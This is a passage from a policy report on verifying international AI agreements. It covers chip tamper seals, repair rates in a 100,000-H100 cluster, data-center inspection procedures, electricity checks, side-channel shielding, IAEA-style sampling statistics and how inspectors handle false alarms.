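A tamper detector offers less certainty. Its success depends on how much the attack disturbs the board, how sensitive the instrument is and how much the readings vary without tampering. Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measured the first two and no comprehensive study of the third. Researchers usually report that their method detected some attacks they chose themselves, so there is no good way to compare methods.

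The PUF cover is partly an exception. Immler and colleagues measured its noise, variation between covers and drift with temperature. They also calculated how much of the key a hole would destroy, but they too chose the attacks themselves.

In their survey, Harrison and colleagues advise starting with encryption and authentication and using tamper detection to fill the gaps. This seems right for AI chips, but the gaps are larger when the owner is the adversary. They note that many designers reasonably ignore attacks on the inside of a chip because these cost more than the attacker could gain. A state trying to evade a treaty might well pay for such an attack, and the survey accepts that systems facing such adversaries also need chip-level tamper detection.

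The owner can also break an agreement without reading or changing any protected data, for example by moving a server to another building. Harrison and colleagues say that encryption does not prevent changes to the hardware itself. They recommend tamper detection for power regulators and other simple circuits, which cannot run cryptography. Their criticism therefore leaves a role for seals alongside attestation, but it undermines any confident estimate of the probability that a seal on a circuit board would detect tampering by a state.

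### Repairs in a cluster of 100,000 chips

How often would technicians have to break the seals? Meta published failure figures for a large cluster in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its account of training an AI model on 16,384 H100 chips. Over 54 days, unexpected problems interrupted the training 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory, which makes 220 chip failures. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same rate would give

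(220 ÷ 54) × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 25 failures a day,

or about 9% of the chips each year. This is only a rough guide to repairs. Restarting the chip may have cured some of the faults, while broken network cards and power supplies would add to the openings. Newer chips may also be more or less reliable. At 2% a year there would be five or six failures a day.

Technicians would open about 25 units a day whether the seals were on single chips, servers or racks, but each opening would expose more chips if the seals were on servers, and more still if they were on racks. The table assumes that chips fail independently and that technicians open a unit whenever a chip inside it fails, so the share of units that stay sealed for a year is *e*^(−0.09*n*), where *n* is the number of chips in each unit.

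| Sealed unit | Chips inside | Units in the cluster | Average time between openings of one unit | Units still sealed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-chip module | 1 | 100,000 | 11 years | 91% |
| Server | 8 | 12,500 | 16 months | 48% |
| Rack | 72 | 1,389 | 8 weeks | About 2 racks |
| Room | 100,000 | 1 | 1 hour | None |

An inspector who returned after a year would find almost every rack seal broken during legitimate repairs, so the rack seals would be useless without a record of those repairs. About half the servers would still have their original seals.

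One remedy is to have inspectors watch the repairs. If each took an hour, 25 repairs a day would occupy three inspectors full time, every day of the year. That is over 1,100 working days at a single site, or about 8% of the days that IAEA staff spent in the field in 2022. Cameras would be cheaper, but someone would have to review the recordings, and a technician leaning over an open server can block much of the camera's view. Petrie and Aarne suggest strict access procedures so that an owner cannot disguise tampering as maintenance.

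Another remedy is to put spare chips inside the sealed unit and leave the failed ones where they are. For a 96% chance of getting through the year without a repair, two of the eight chips in a server would have to be spares, or eleven of the 72 in a rack. The owner would have to buy 33% more chips than it needed with sealed servers, but only 18% more with sealed racks, because the share of chips that fail varies less in a larger group. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept an extra cost of about 5% to satisfy regulations and perhaps 20% if their leaders strongly supported the scheme, which would be just enough for sealed racks.

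Spare chips work only if the network can route data around a failed chip. This is simpler in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where each chip connects to its neighbours in a grid. Spare chips also don't help if a pump or power supply fails.

The third remedy is to replace the whole sealed unit and send the faulty one to a workshop that both sides monitor. This works best with small units. With sealed servers, the owner would remove about 9,000 of its 12,500 servers each year, most of them with seven good chips inside. With sealed racks, it would replace the equivalent of the entire cluster every eight weeks. With single-chip modules, it would replace about 9,000 chips a year. These would cost $270 million at $30,000 each, but even without seals, the owner would have to replace any chips that were beyond repair.

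The most practical arrangement would probably combine a permanent cover on each chip with an ordinary passive seal on each server. Technicians could open a server on camera to replace a fan or a cable, and the covers would still protect the chips inside. They would replace a failed chip together with its cover. But nobody has demonstrated a cover that can survive on a 1,200-watt chip and withstand a serious attempt to defeat it. Until someone does, the verifier has to rely on the repair record for all eight chips each time a technician opens a server.

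## What an inspection of an AI data center would involve

Seals and repair records are useful only if inspectors come to check them. Harack and colleagues expect a verifier to need many inspectors when a data center first comes under an agreement, and few afterwards. They give three reasons for later visits: the owner wants to replace or rearrange equipment, the verifier picks the site at random, or the verifier suspects something and demands a challenge inspection.

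*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors would do. They would match chip identifiers against the declared inventory, confirm that the owner uses only approved chip models, check that the site's total computing power is within the agreed limit, look for signs of tampering and review security. They would also read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs. The paper does not put these tasks in order, but it describes the sequence that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) follows at chemical plants: a tour of the site, a detailed plan, the physical inspection and a review of the records. The task list, the OPCW sequence and New START's rules are enough to sketch an inspection of a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers.

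### The first visit

The first inspection would be easiest just after installation. The owner has least to hide then, because the chips do not yet hold any AI models or customer data, and the visit interrupts no paying work. Stopping a working cluster would be expensive. 100,000 chips at $30,000 each cost $3 billion, so if they last four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million of hardware.

1. Before the inspectors arrive, the owner hands over floor plans, cabling diagrams and a list of every AI chip with its identifier and position.
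2. The inspectors walk through the building with the plans. They measure the rooms and trace the data lines, power cables and coolant pipes, looking for anything the plans leave out.
3. They count the racks and servers and open a sample of servers to count the chips inside.
4. They read the identifiers and compare them with the owner's list.
5. They run attestation on the spot. An inspector connects a device directly to a server after the owner has unplugged its other network cables. Unless the server contains a hidden transmitter, the signed reply must then come from a chip inside it, which ties the chip's key to a place.
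6. The owner runs every declared chip at full load while the inspectors record how much electricity the site draws.
7. The inspectors choose a few units at random and take them away for laboratory examination.
8. They seal the servers, photograph the seals, and install cameras and sensors. Both sides sign a report.

Tracing the cables could be the hardest of these steps. An owner can easily show that a declared server exists, but showing that a building has no undeclared link to the outside requires searching every place where one could be. Harack and colleagues point out that this search gets harder as transmitters, and the drones that could carry them in, get smaller.

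The sealing would take the most time. Suppose two inspectors work six hours a day and need ten minutes to check a server's label, seal the server and photograph the seal. One pair would need 347 days for 12,500 servers, so ten pairs would need about seven weeks. If they also opened every server and spent an hour on each, that work would take the same ten pairs 42 weeks, so they would have to open only a sample.

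### Short-notice visits

On later visits, inspectors would mainly look for changes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that they confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. A freeze like New START's would help by barring anyone at the site from removing a server, moving a cable or opening a sealed lid after the inspectors had named the site and before they arrived.

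The freeze would protect evidence about hardware much better than evidence about software. Removing a thousand servers takes lorries and many hours, but an owner can stop a forbidden training run and delete its files within minutes. By the time inspectors arrive, the only evidence of what the chips computed will be in records the owner cannot alter, such as hashes that a network tap has already sent to the verifier. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs and concealed hardware as the ways to evade a data center inspection.

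At the site, the owner would first hand over a current inventory and a log of all repairs since the last visit. The inspectors would choose which servers to see only after receiving these records, as with New START's warhead counts. At each chosen server, they would read the identifiers and compare the seal with its reference picture. For every broken seal, they would look for a matching entry in the repair log and a matching camera recording. They would then challenge the chips to attest, and read the electricity meter.

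How closely inspectors examined each server would depend on how much disruption the owner had agreed to accept. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, ranks the methods roughly as follows.

| Method | What it could reveal | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Looking and measuring from outside | Damaged shielding, missing seals | Almost none, so inspectors could cover most of a data center |
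| Opening a server | Undeclared parts, such as an extra hard drive | The server is out of use meanwhile |
| X-raying parts and comparing them with a known good example | Differences from the official design | The server is out of use for longer |
| Taking hardware apart in a laboratory | Devices that someone has hidden during manufacture | The hardware itself |

MIRI prices a rack at $4 million, so taking ten apart would destroy about $40 million of equipment each time. MIRI is unsure whether even this would give inspectors the advantage over a state that had hidden something well. It suggests concentrating on parts that are likely hiding places and cheap to replace.

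### Challenge visits

A challenge visit starts from a specific suspicion, for example because a sensor raised an alarm, the electricity figures were inconsistent, or an employee reported a second machine hall. The building may never have been declared, in which case inspectors could not begin by comparing it with a declaration.

Inspectors would probably secure the exits and then go to the power and cooling equipment, because hidden chips need both. Starting there would also make the inspection less intrusive. An H100 with its share of the server uses about 1.3 kilowatts, so a room that draws 50 kilowatts cannot be running more than about 38 of them. If the room is a military command post, the inspectors might only measure its power supply and not go in. If they do find chips, they can read the identifiers and check whether the owner has declared them anywhere.

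Challenge visits need broader rights than routine ones. According to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, treaties that create an international inspectorate tend to give it access to whole areas, whereas states that inspect each other directly tend to examine particular items in more depth. An AI agreement would need both kinds of access, because inspectors would examine individual servers on routine visits and may need to search a site on challenge visits. Challenge inspections have mostly appeared in treaties with many members, so an agreement that might begin with only the United States and China would have few precedents to follow.

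Harack and colleagues warn that a state could abuse the right to demand a visit to see something unrelated to the agreement. The historical record suggests that states may also fail to use this right when they should. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, write that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. They propose that certain anomalies in monitoring data should trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This might work for a clear signal such as a missing server. For ambiguous signals, states would instead argue during negotiations over what counts as an anomaly, and a threshold low enough to catch a careful cheater would also trigger many visits over false alarms.

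Even if an inspection were triggered automatically, the owner could still refuse to let inspectors in. Iran's refusals since 2025 show that a right of access depends on the inspected state's continued consent.

### Checking the inventory against the electricity

Electricity offers a check that does not depend on the chips' own reports. From the declared inventory, inspectors can calculate how much power a site should draw:

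*P* = *k* × Σ *n* × *p* × *u* + *P*₀.

For each type of chip, *n* is the number declared, *p* is the power that one chip and its share of the server use at full load, and *u* is the average load as a fraction of the maximum. The factor *k* allows for cooling, and *P*₀ covers everything else in the building. A meter reading well above *P* suggests that something undeclared is running.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. If inspectors could predict that draw to within 5%, an owner could hide about 6.5 megawatts within the margin of error, enough to run 5,000 H100s. That is too many to ignore, because several sites of that size might be able to share one large training run. Computing per watt has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so hidden chips two years newer than the H100 could do the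 work of about 12,800 H100s on the same electricity. Predicting the draw is even harder where old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones, share a building.

The owner also controls *u*. It could switch off any hidden chips during the full-load test, and on an ordinary day it could slow the declared chips and use the spare electricity to run the hidden ones. Inspectors therefore need meter readings for the whole period between visits, covering any on-site generators, and separate evidence of how hard the declared chips were working. Even then, they could only set an upper limit on hidden computing. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse measurements to reveal mainly large violations.

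Detailed power measurements would worry the owner. Harack and colleagues report that someone who samples a GPU's power a thousand times a second can extract data from the readings, even when confidential computing is switched on. They consider this infeasible when the readings are totals for many machines. An hourly total for each hall would probably suit both sides, although the verifier could still use it to estimate how much computing the owner does, which some owners would consider secret.

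### Watching between visits

Once the inspectors leave, a technician could alter anything they checked. To address this, Cankaya groups the contents of a data center by how far continuous monitoring and inspection can establish trust in them.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Watch continuously | People who enter or leave and the devices they handle; radio and sound from the servers; the cabling of the verifier's equipment; the outer perimeter |
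| Inspect occasionally, at random | Simple optical parts on which both sides depend; whether the verifier's sensors behave as specified; who made each monitoring or auditing device; any seals |
| Never trust, even after inspection | Any chip that processes information, unless the party relying on it made it domestically; any software, unless that party wrote it domestically or someone can formally prove that it is correct |

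The AI chips fall into the last group when the verifier's own country did not make them. Even if inspectors examined an H100 for a month, Cankaya would not have the verifier rely on its attestation report. He wants inspectors to check that the equipment is in the right place with the right cables, which they can see, rather than judge what is inside the chips. His list is a set of assertions based on his research and conversations with security experts, and he invites readers to dispute it.

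The scheme depends heavily on monitoring people inside the building. Data centers already record who enters and usually have cameras, but these belong to the owner. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors would therefore install their own cameras and point them at the chips to see whether anyone removes, adds or modifies one. For each repair, they could then compare the entry log, the pictures and the owner's account. Aarne would give third parties access to tamper-evident cameras but notes that nobody has yet written standards that an agreement could refer to.

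If one camera can cover ten racks from one side, a cluster with 1,389 racks needs about 280 cameras to see the fronts and backs. That is a fifth of the number the IAEA was operating or had ready worldwide at the end of 2022.

Other sensors could record what the pictures miss. Harack and colleagues suggest infrared cameras, sound detectors, radar and accelerometers, which could register someone drilling into a server or lifting it out. They argue that such sensors would not affect the owner's security if the two sides installed them correctly, since none could show what the chips were computing. This seems too optimistic, because they also acknowledge that an exact time attached to a local measurement, such as a loud noise, could help someone locate a secret military site.

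Cankaya proposes that the verifier's radio and sound sensors should send the verifier nothing except an alarm when they detect a violation. The owner would then have little to fear from them. But the verifier would learn from a silent sensor only that it had not gone off, so both sides would have to test the sensors from time to time.

### Signals that bypass the cables

Cankaya wants to listen for radio and sound because a network tap can record only what passes along its cable. If a server also communicates by radio, through vibrations in the floor, or along its power line, the verifier's records are incomplete.

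MIRI's study examines the cost of limiting hidden communication through these other routes to a few kilobits per second, which is much cheaper than stopping every signal. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years. Data centers that share a training run have to exchange data at a far higher rate.

The limit of five kilobits per second offers less protection if a forbidden model is already inside, because it still lets through 54 megabytes a day, or roughly nine million words of plain text. But a single modern AI chip can generate text faster than this, so an owner could not get much use from thousands of hidden chips behind the limit. MIRI suggests periodically erasing the servers' memory as a further precaution.

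The proposed defences weaken the signal, drown it in noise or make it easier to detect. They include metal enclosures around groups of racks, jammers, filters on power cables, and air gaps that stop vibrations. MIRI bases them on a formula from information theory for the most data a channel can carry:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

*C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency range, *S* is the strength of the signal and *N* is the strength of the noise. To limit a one-gigahertz-wide channel to one kilobit per second, the verifier has to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing shielded enclosures can weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion. An enclosure for AI racks would do worse because it needs openings for air, power and data, so MIRI adds the jammers.

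MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The parts for a cluster of 1,389 racks would cost $6 million to $26 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the power filters, which manufacturers now build largely by hand. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of a whole verification system below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, so these figures leave room for the taps and cameras. They exclude the guards and inspectors needed to stop the owner from removing the shielding. MIRI spent three weeks on the study and expects states to want a working prototype, and an attempt to defeat it, before they trust the design.

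### What the owner would fear

A company might fear that inspectors would steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which may have cost billions of dollars to produce. It would also have to protect its customers' data and the design of its cluster, which a competitor could copy. A government would worry that a floor plan would show an enemy what to bomb or where to cut the power. Iraq under Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because it feared they would expose the security apparatus protecting the regime.

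Harack and colleagues think these fears are manageable. Inspectors walking through a data center would see the layout, equipment and connections they came to check, but they couldn't read a model's weights by looking at a rack. Harack and colleagues point out that American and Soviet inspectors visited much more sensitive places under the INF Treaty. They advise states to keep military equipment out of buildings that house AI chips, so that inspectors have less reason to go near it.

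Their argument covers what inspectors can perceive, but the larger danger is what inspectors might carry in or leave behind. Harack and colleagues say that even now no civilian AI data center is believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and a sensor supplied by a rival gives such a state one more way in. The rules for instruments would therefore matter as much as the rules for people.

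An inspection of an AI data center could follow the model of New START's rules on escorts, equipment and covers. Escorts could lead inspectors along an agreed route, switch off the screens and cover any racks not being inspected. They could allow only instruments of an approved model, after the owner had taken one apart to check it. Cankaya adds that the owner might insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds, who would watch one another.

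A dishonest owner could exploit each of these limits. It could keep undeclared equipment away from the agreed route or under a cover, so inspectors would need the right to choose any rack at the last moment and have it uncovered. An owner that has examined an instrument also knows what the instrument can detect. MIRI would keep the exact sensitivity of some sensors secret for this reason, but an owner could hardly certify a device without knowing its capabilities.

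Removing sample units would probably cause the sharpest disagreement. A server's drives, unlike its main memory, keep their contents without power, and they may hold customer data or part of a model. The owner would want to wipe or remove the drives first, but that could also destroy evidence of a violation. As a compromise, inspectors could watch the wiping and take drives only from servers not yet in service. Harack and colleagues note that negotiators would still have to devise an equivalent for AI hardware of New START's covers.

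### How many inspectors

The existing inspectorates are small. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's inspectorate at about 100 people. IAEA staff spent 14,100 days in the field in 2022. An AI inspectorate would have to be several times larger under the following assumptions, which are guesses meant to show the scale.

| Task | Assumptions | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| First visits | 10 million chips in servers of eight; two inspectors spend ten minutes on each server, six hours a day; the work takes three years | 23,000 |
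| Short-notice visits | 500 sites; two visits a year; six inspectors for four days, including travel | 24,000 |
| Challenge visits | 20 a year; ten inspectors for ten days | 2,000 |
| **Total** | | **49,000** |

That is about three and a half times the IAEA's field days. If each inspector spends 100 days a year at sites, the work needs about 490 inspectors, five times as many as the OPCW has. The first line would not fall to zero after three years, because owners would keep installing new chips.

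The figure of 500 sites is an estimate of how many data centers had a capacity above 10 megawatts in 2023. Many of them held no AI chips, but companies have built many more data centers since. Ten megawatts can power about 7,700 H100s, so a treaty that also covered smaller clusters would require inspecting many more sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that states could reduce the work by moving their AI chips into a few buildings, regardless of who owns the chips.

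The table does not include repairs. For 10 million chips with the failure rate of Meta's H100 cluster, watching every repair in person would take inspectors another 110,000 days a year, more than twice the total for everything else. Cameras or sealed replacement modules would have to take over most of that work. The INF Treaty stationed monitors at Votkinsk, but a treaty could not do the same at every data center. Thirty monitors at each of 500 sites would require 15,000 people, although covering only the ten largest would require 300.

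Recruiting inspectors could be harder than paying their salaries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, so 490 of them would cost $39 million to $64 million a year in salaries, which is little compared with a $3 billion cluster. But they estimate that senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, so it loses experienced staff. The pay gap seems less serious for inspectors who count servers and read seals than for those who judge whether a training record is genuine, and the second group could be small.

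A treaty would also have to settle who employs the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two states supplied the inspectors 95% of the time, whereas treaties with many members used an international body in almost half of cases. International bodies also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. The researchers favour a new international organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send inspectors when something looked wrong. It would have to revise its procedures far more often than the OPCW, whose 1997 rules are still largely in force.

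### Who can enter an AI facility now

Under current law, officials can examine AI models more easily than the buildings that house them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model and ask its provider for access through a programming interface or for the source code. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models, which took effect in August 2026, do not expressly include a right to search a data center and count its chips. National authorities that regulate products have stronger powers over AI systems sold in the EU, because EU product law provides for unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. But they use these powers to check products against European rules, and the powers do not extend to data centers outside the EU, such as those in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

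The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems. American officials would examine the systems under American law, so a Chinese inspector would still need a treaty to enter a US data center.

The published designs are not yet based on pilot inspections. In 2026 Cankaya was still asking for criticism of his system before any laboratory tests, and MIRI's defences had not been prototyped. Two friendly states could hold a trial inspection without waiting for a treaty, and the trial would at least show how long it takes to check and seal a server.

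## How many machines to check, and what to do when one fails the check

Inspectors on a short visit can check only some of a cluster's servers. Their chance of catching a cheating owner depends on how many servers they check, how many the owner has altered, and how often a check on an altered server reveals the tampering.

Suppose the owner has altered *d* of the *N* servers and the inspectors pick *n* at random. Any one altered server has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample. If a check on an altered server reveals the tampering with probability *s*, the inspectors catch that server with probability *s* × *n*/*N*. The owner gets away with it only if they miss all *d* servers, so the chance of catching at least one is about

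*P* = 1 − (1 − *s* × *n*/*N*)^*d*.

Rearranging this gives the number of servers to check for a chosen *P*:

*n* = (*N*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*d*)).

The IAEA uses the same approximation when every check is reliable. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that it gives at most three more checks than needed in the cases that matter for safeguards.

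For a cluster of 12,500 servers with eight chips each, a 95% chance of detection requires the following.

| Altered servers | Chips inside them | Checks needed if every check notices tampering | Checks needed if half of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 10,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 125 | 1,000 | 296 | 592 |
| 10 | 80 | 3,236 | 6,472 |
| 1 | 8 | 11,875 | Impossible: checking every server gives only 50% |

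If each server takes ten minutes, six inspectors working in pairs could check 296 servers in just under three days but would need 30 days to check 3,236.

Smaller violations take more checks to find. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered server, inspectors need a random sample large enough to contain about three on average. If the owner has altered one server in 100, that takes about 300 checks, whether the cluster has ten thousand servers or a million. If the owner has altered one in 1,250, it takes thousands. An agreement therefore has to specify the smallest violation worth catching before anyone can calculate how many inspectors it needs.

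An owner can also spread a violation over several sites. If it divided 125 altered servers among ten clusters of this size, and inspectors checked 296 servers at only one, they would have about a 26% chance of finding an altered server. To get back to 95%, they would have to check 296 servers at each of the ten clusters.

### Keeping the sample unpredictable

The formula holds only if the owner cannot predict which servers the inspectors will choose. If the owner knew that inspectors always checked the racks nearest the entrance, the owner would put the altered servers at the back, and the chance of detection would be zero however many servers the inspectors checked. Altered servers would also escape detection in any area that the owner can declare off limits.

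The owner must also be unable to rearrange machines after inspectors select which ones to check. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, one way to conceal a diversion of nuclear material is to borrow material from another plant for the length of an inspection. An owner could likewise borrow servers that would pass the check from another of its sites, so inspectors would sometimes need to visit two sites at once.

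The owner may suspect that the draw isn't random and that the inspectors are picking out a particular customer's servers. To prevent this, each side could choose a secret number and give the other a hash of it. Both would then reveal their numbers, which together would determine the sample, so neither side could control the result alone. The inspectors would still want to choose a few suspicious-looking servers themselves.

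### How the IAEA plans its samples

The IAEA plans its samples to give a chosen probability of finding at least one defective item if a "significant quantity" of nuclear material is missing. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms.

*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) considers a pond that holds 2,500 used fuel assemblies. Each assembly is a bundle of 96 rods that together contain 2 kilograms of plutonium. A state that wanted 8 kilograms could take every rod from four assemblies or a single rod from each of 384. Inspectors have three instruments, and the quick ones detect only large thefts.

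| Instrument | What it notices | Time per assembly | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer for the blue glow of used fuel | All the rods missing | 3 seconds | 74 | 172 |
| Digital version of the viewer | At least 30% missing | 1 minute | 203 | 543 |
| Gamma-ray scanner | Any rod missing | 7 minutes | 121 | 379 |
| **Total time** | | | **17 hours** | **53 hours** |

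The inspectors' task is hardest when the state takes just too little from each assembly for an instrument to detect. If it takes 28 rods from each of 14 assemblies, neither viewer will detect the theft, and the inspectors need 379 scans for a 90% chance of including one of the 14. Krieger and colleagues consider the 53 hours of measurement unrealistic. The IAEA's targets can be much lower than 90%. Its glossary gives the example of checking fresh fuel with a 50% chance of detecting a gross defect. For a 50% chance of finding at least one of 125 altered servers, inspectors would need only 69 perfect checks.

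These plans assume that the state takes the same number of rods from every assembly it tampers with. In one example where the numbers differed, a plan designed for a 50% chance of detection achieved about 91%, but Krieger and colleagues leave open whether uneven removal is always easier to catch.

Inspectors at a data center could combine methods in the same way. They could read the seals on several hundred servers, have the chips in some of them attest on the spot, open a few dozen, and send two or three to a laboratory. An owner planning to cheat would then have to consider the most thorough check as well as the most common one. The owner would also want to alter as few servers as possible and run as much forbidden work as possible on each. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models the nuclear equivalent, in which an operator takes all the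 material from as few items as possible.

### When the check itself is blind

Krieger and colleagues do not consider dummy rods that imitate the signal of real ones, but chip inspectors may already have encountered the equivalent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the charges, inspectors were shown non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. Reading the serial number has an *s* of almost zero against such a replica, so reading it on ten times as many servers would not help.

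Avellar and Grunewald would check serial numbers first, then confirm them by having powered-on chips attest. They also propose random return requests, in which the verifier names a chip by serial number and gives its owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby embassy or consulate. A late or missing chip, or one with signs of tampering, would trigger an investigation. The deadline makes it hard to fetch the chip from another country, and the verifier can examine the chip more thoroughly than inspectors could on site. But each request would break the seals on a server, so the method is better for checking where chips are than for checking whether anyone has altered the servers.

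The value of *s* is the least reliable number in the calculation, because an owner can practice on its own copies of the seals until it finds a method of tampering that the check misses. A value of 0.5 could mean that inspectors miss half of all tampering by chance, in which case doubling the sample makes up for it. It could also mean that the check always catches one method and never catches another. A competent owner would then use the second method, and a sample of any size would miss it.

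### Returning with a fresh sample

If an alteration stays in place, each new visit gives the inspectors another chance to find it. With only ten altered servers, 296 perfect checks have a 21% chance of finding at least one. After 13 such visits, the chance rises above 95%. At two visits a year, that takes six and a half years. It also takes 3,848 checks, compared with 3,236 in a single visit, because the inspectors will check some servers more than once by chance.

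Inspectors can split the same number of checks across smaller visits without lowering the chance of detection. Four visits of 74 checks each together give the same 95% chance of finding at least one of 125 altered servers as one visit of 296 checks. Inspectors will often find one sooner this way, but they have to travel four times.

Repeated inspections don't help if the owner can finish the violation and restore the servers between two visits. The IAEA sets the frequency of its checks partly by how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts, which it estimates at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in used fuel. For AI chips, the corresponding time would be the length of a forbidden training run. If the run took three months, inspectors who came every six months could miss it unless altering the servers left lasting traces.

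### Three alarms at an honest site

The calculation so far assumes that every sound server passes the check. In practice, dust, age, a careless technician or a missing entry in the repair log will make some of them fail. If 1% of sound servers fail, 296 checks at an honest site will produce about three false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 95%, the same as the chance of catching an owner who has altered 125 servers. Finding a broken seal is therefore almost no evidence that the owner is cheating.

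The number of alarms is not much more informative. At the cheating site, the inspectors would get about six alarms, three from altered servers plus the three false ones. If they accused the owner only after seven or more alarms, they would wrongly accuse an honest owner on about 3% of visits and catch the cheater on only 38%. So they have to find out what caused each alarm. Most causes will be innocent. If one cluster in twenty were cheating on this scale, only about one alarm in 21 would come from an altered server.

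A rate of 1% may also be optimistic. At the rate first seen in the Puck tests, five false alarms in 83, there would be about 18 per visit. Repairs are another source of false alarms. At the failure rate of Meta's H100 cluster, technicians would have opened about 30% of the servers in six months, so 89 of the 296 would carry a replacement seal that inspectors must match with the repair log. If one log entry in thirty were wrong, there would be about three false alarms. But the number of openings is uncertain. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced only about 0.45% a year. At that rate, only about five of the 296 servers would have a replacement seal.

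A second, different test removes most false alarms with little extra work. If it also fails 1% of sound servers, and for unrelated reasons, both tests will fail the same sound server about once in 34 visits. But requiring a server to fail both tests lowers *s*. If each test detects 90% of tampering, both will detect it only 81% of the time, and the inspectors will need 365 checks instead of 296. A second photograph of a yellowed seal would not count as a different test, because it would fail for the same reason as the first.

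### From an alarm to an accusation

The IAEA investigates an alarm before deciding whether there was a violation. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, its inspectors compare their measurement of each item with the operator's figure and look for the cause if the difference exceeds a threshold. In *Verification Sampling Techniques in a Safeguards Situation*, Stewart and Schneider likewise say that the statistics only justify an investigation, which then has to find evidence of a diversion or of an attempt to conceal one.

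Inspectors first recheck the result, either by measuring the item again or, in harder cases, by recounting and remeasuring the plant's whole inventory. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA commonly does this after some ambiguous findings, although it is slow and expensive. The agency also asks the state for an explanation and, if that is inadequate, can ask to see more places. After that, the matter passes to governments.

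North Korea's case went through all of these steps in about a year. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples did not fit the country's account of the plutonium it had separated. The agency asked for an explanation and then for access to two sites it believed held nuclear waste. North Korea refused access, saying the sites were military. In April 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. Laboratory analysis could show that the declaration was wrong, but governments had to decide what the refusal meant and what to do about it.

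The *Article-by-Article Analysis* of New START explains that inspectors with a question about an object or building asked their escorts, who had to provide any clarification that might help. If that did not settle the matter, a photograph and both sides' comments went into the inspection report, since the treaty had no board that could vote on it. If inspectors found a missile in a supposedly empty launcher, they could count its warheads at once, in addition to those on the missile they had originally chosen.

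Unresolved questions went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a confidential forum of the two governments. Either government could call a session and put any question on the agenda, and the commission normally met at least twice a year. It could settle questions about compliance and agree on extra measures to make the treaty work better, but either government could block any decision. Russia postponed a session due to open in Cairo in November 2022, three months before it suspended the treaty.

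The treaty also required a country that thought its own actions might look suspicious to take steps to avoid a misunderstanding, such as explaining the actions in advance. A similar rule would be easy to adopt for AI chips. An owner could report a firmware update, a power failure or a faulty batch of seals before inspectors found its effects.

### Responses short of an accusation

Baker and colleagues set out increasingly harsh responses to ambiguous evidence about AI chips. The verifier would first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission. It could then make random checks more frequent at the suspicious site and send more analysts there. The extra burden would give owners a reason to keep their logs in order. If doubts remained, the owner might let compliance tests reveal more than a yes or no, or let people examine its declarations directly. Finally, the verifier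 would read the owner's code.

In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those chips, but leaving a cluster of 100,000 H100s idle for a week would cost about $14 million in wasted hardware, so nobody would agree to a pause for every broken seal.

Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or a full penalty with some probability, when the evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Otherwise an owner could build up a serious violation from many small ones, each too ambiguous to punish. But an honest owner with unreliable seals would face these penalties too. A fair version might start by charging the owner for the extra inspections and reserve heavier penalties for a pattern of alarms that malfunctions could not plausibly explain.

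### Hiding behind malfunctions

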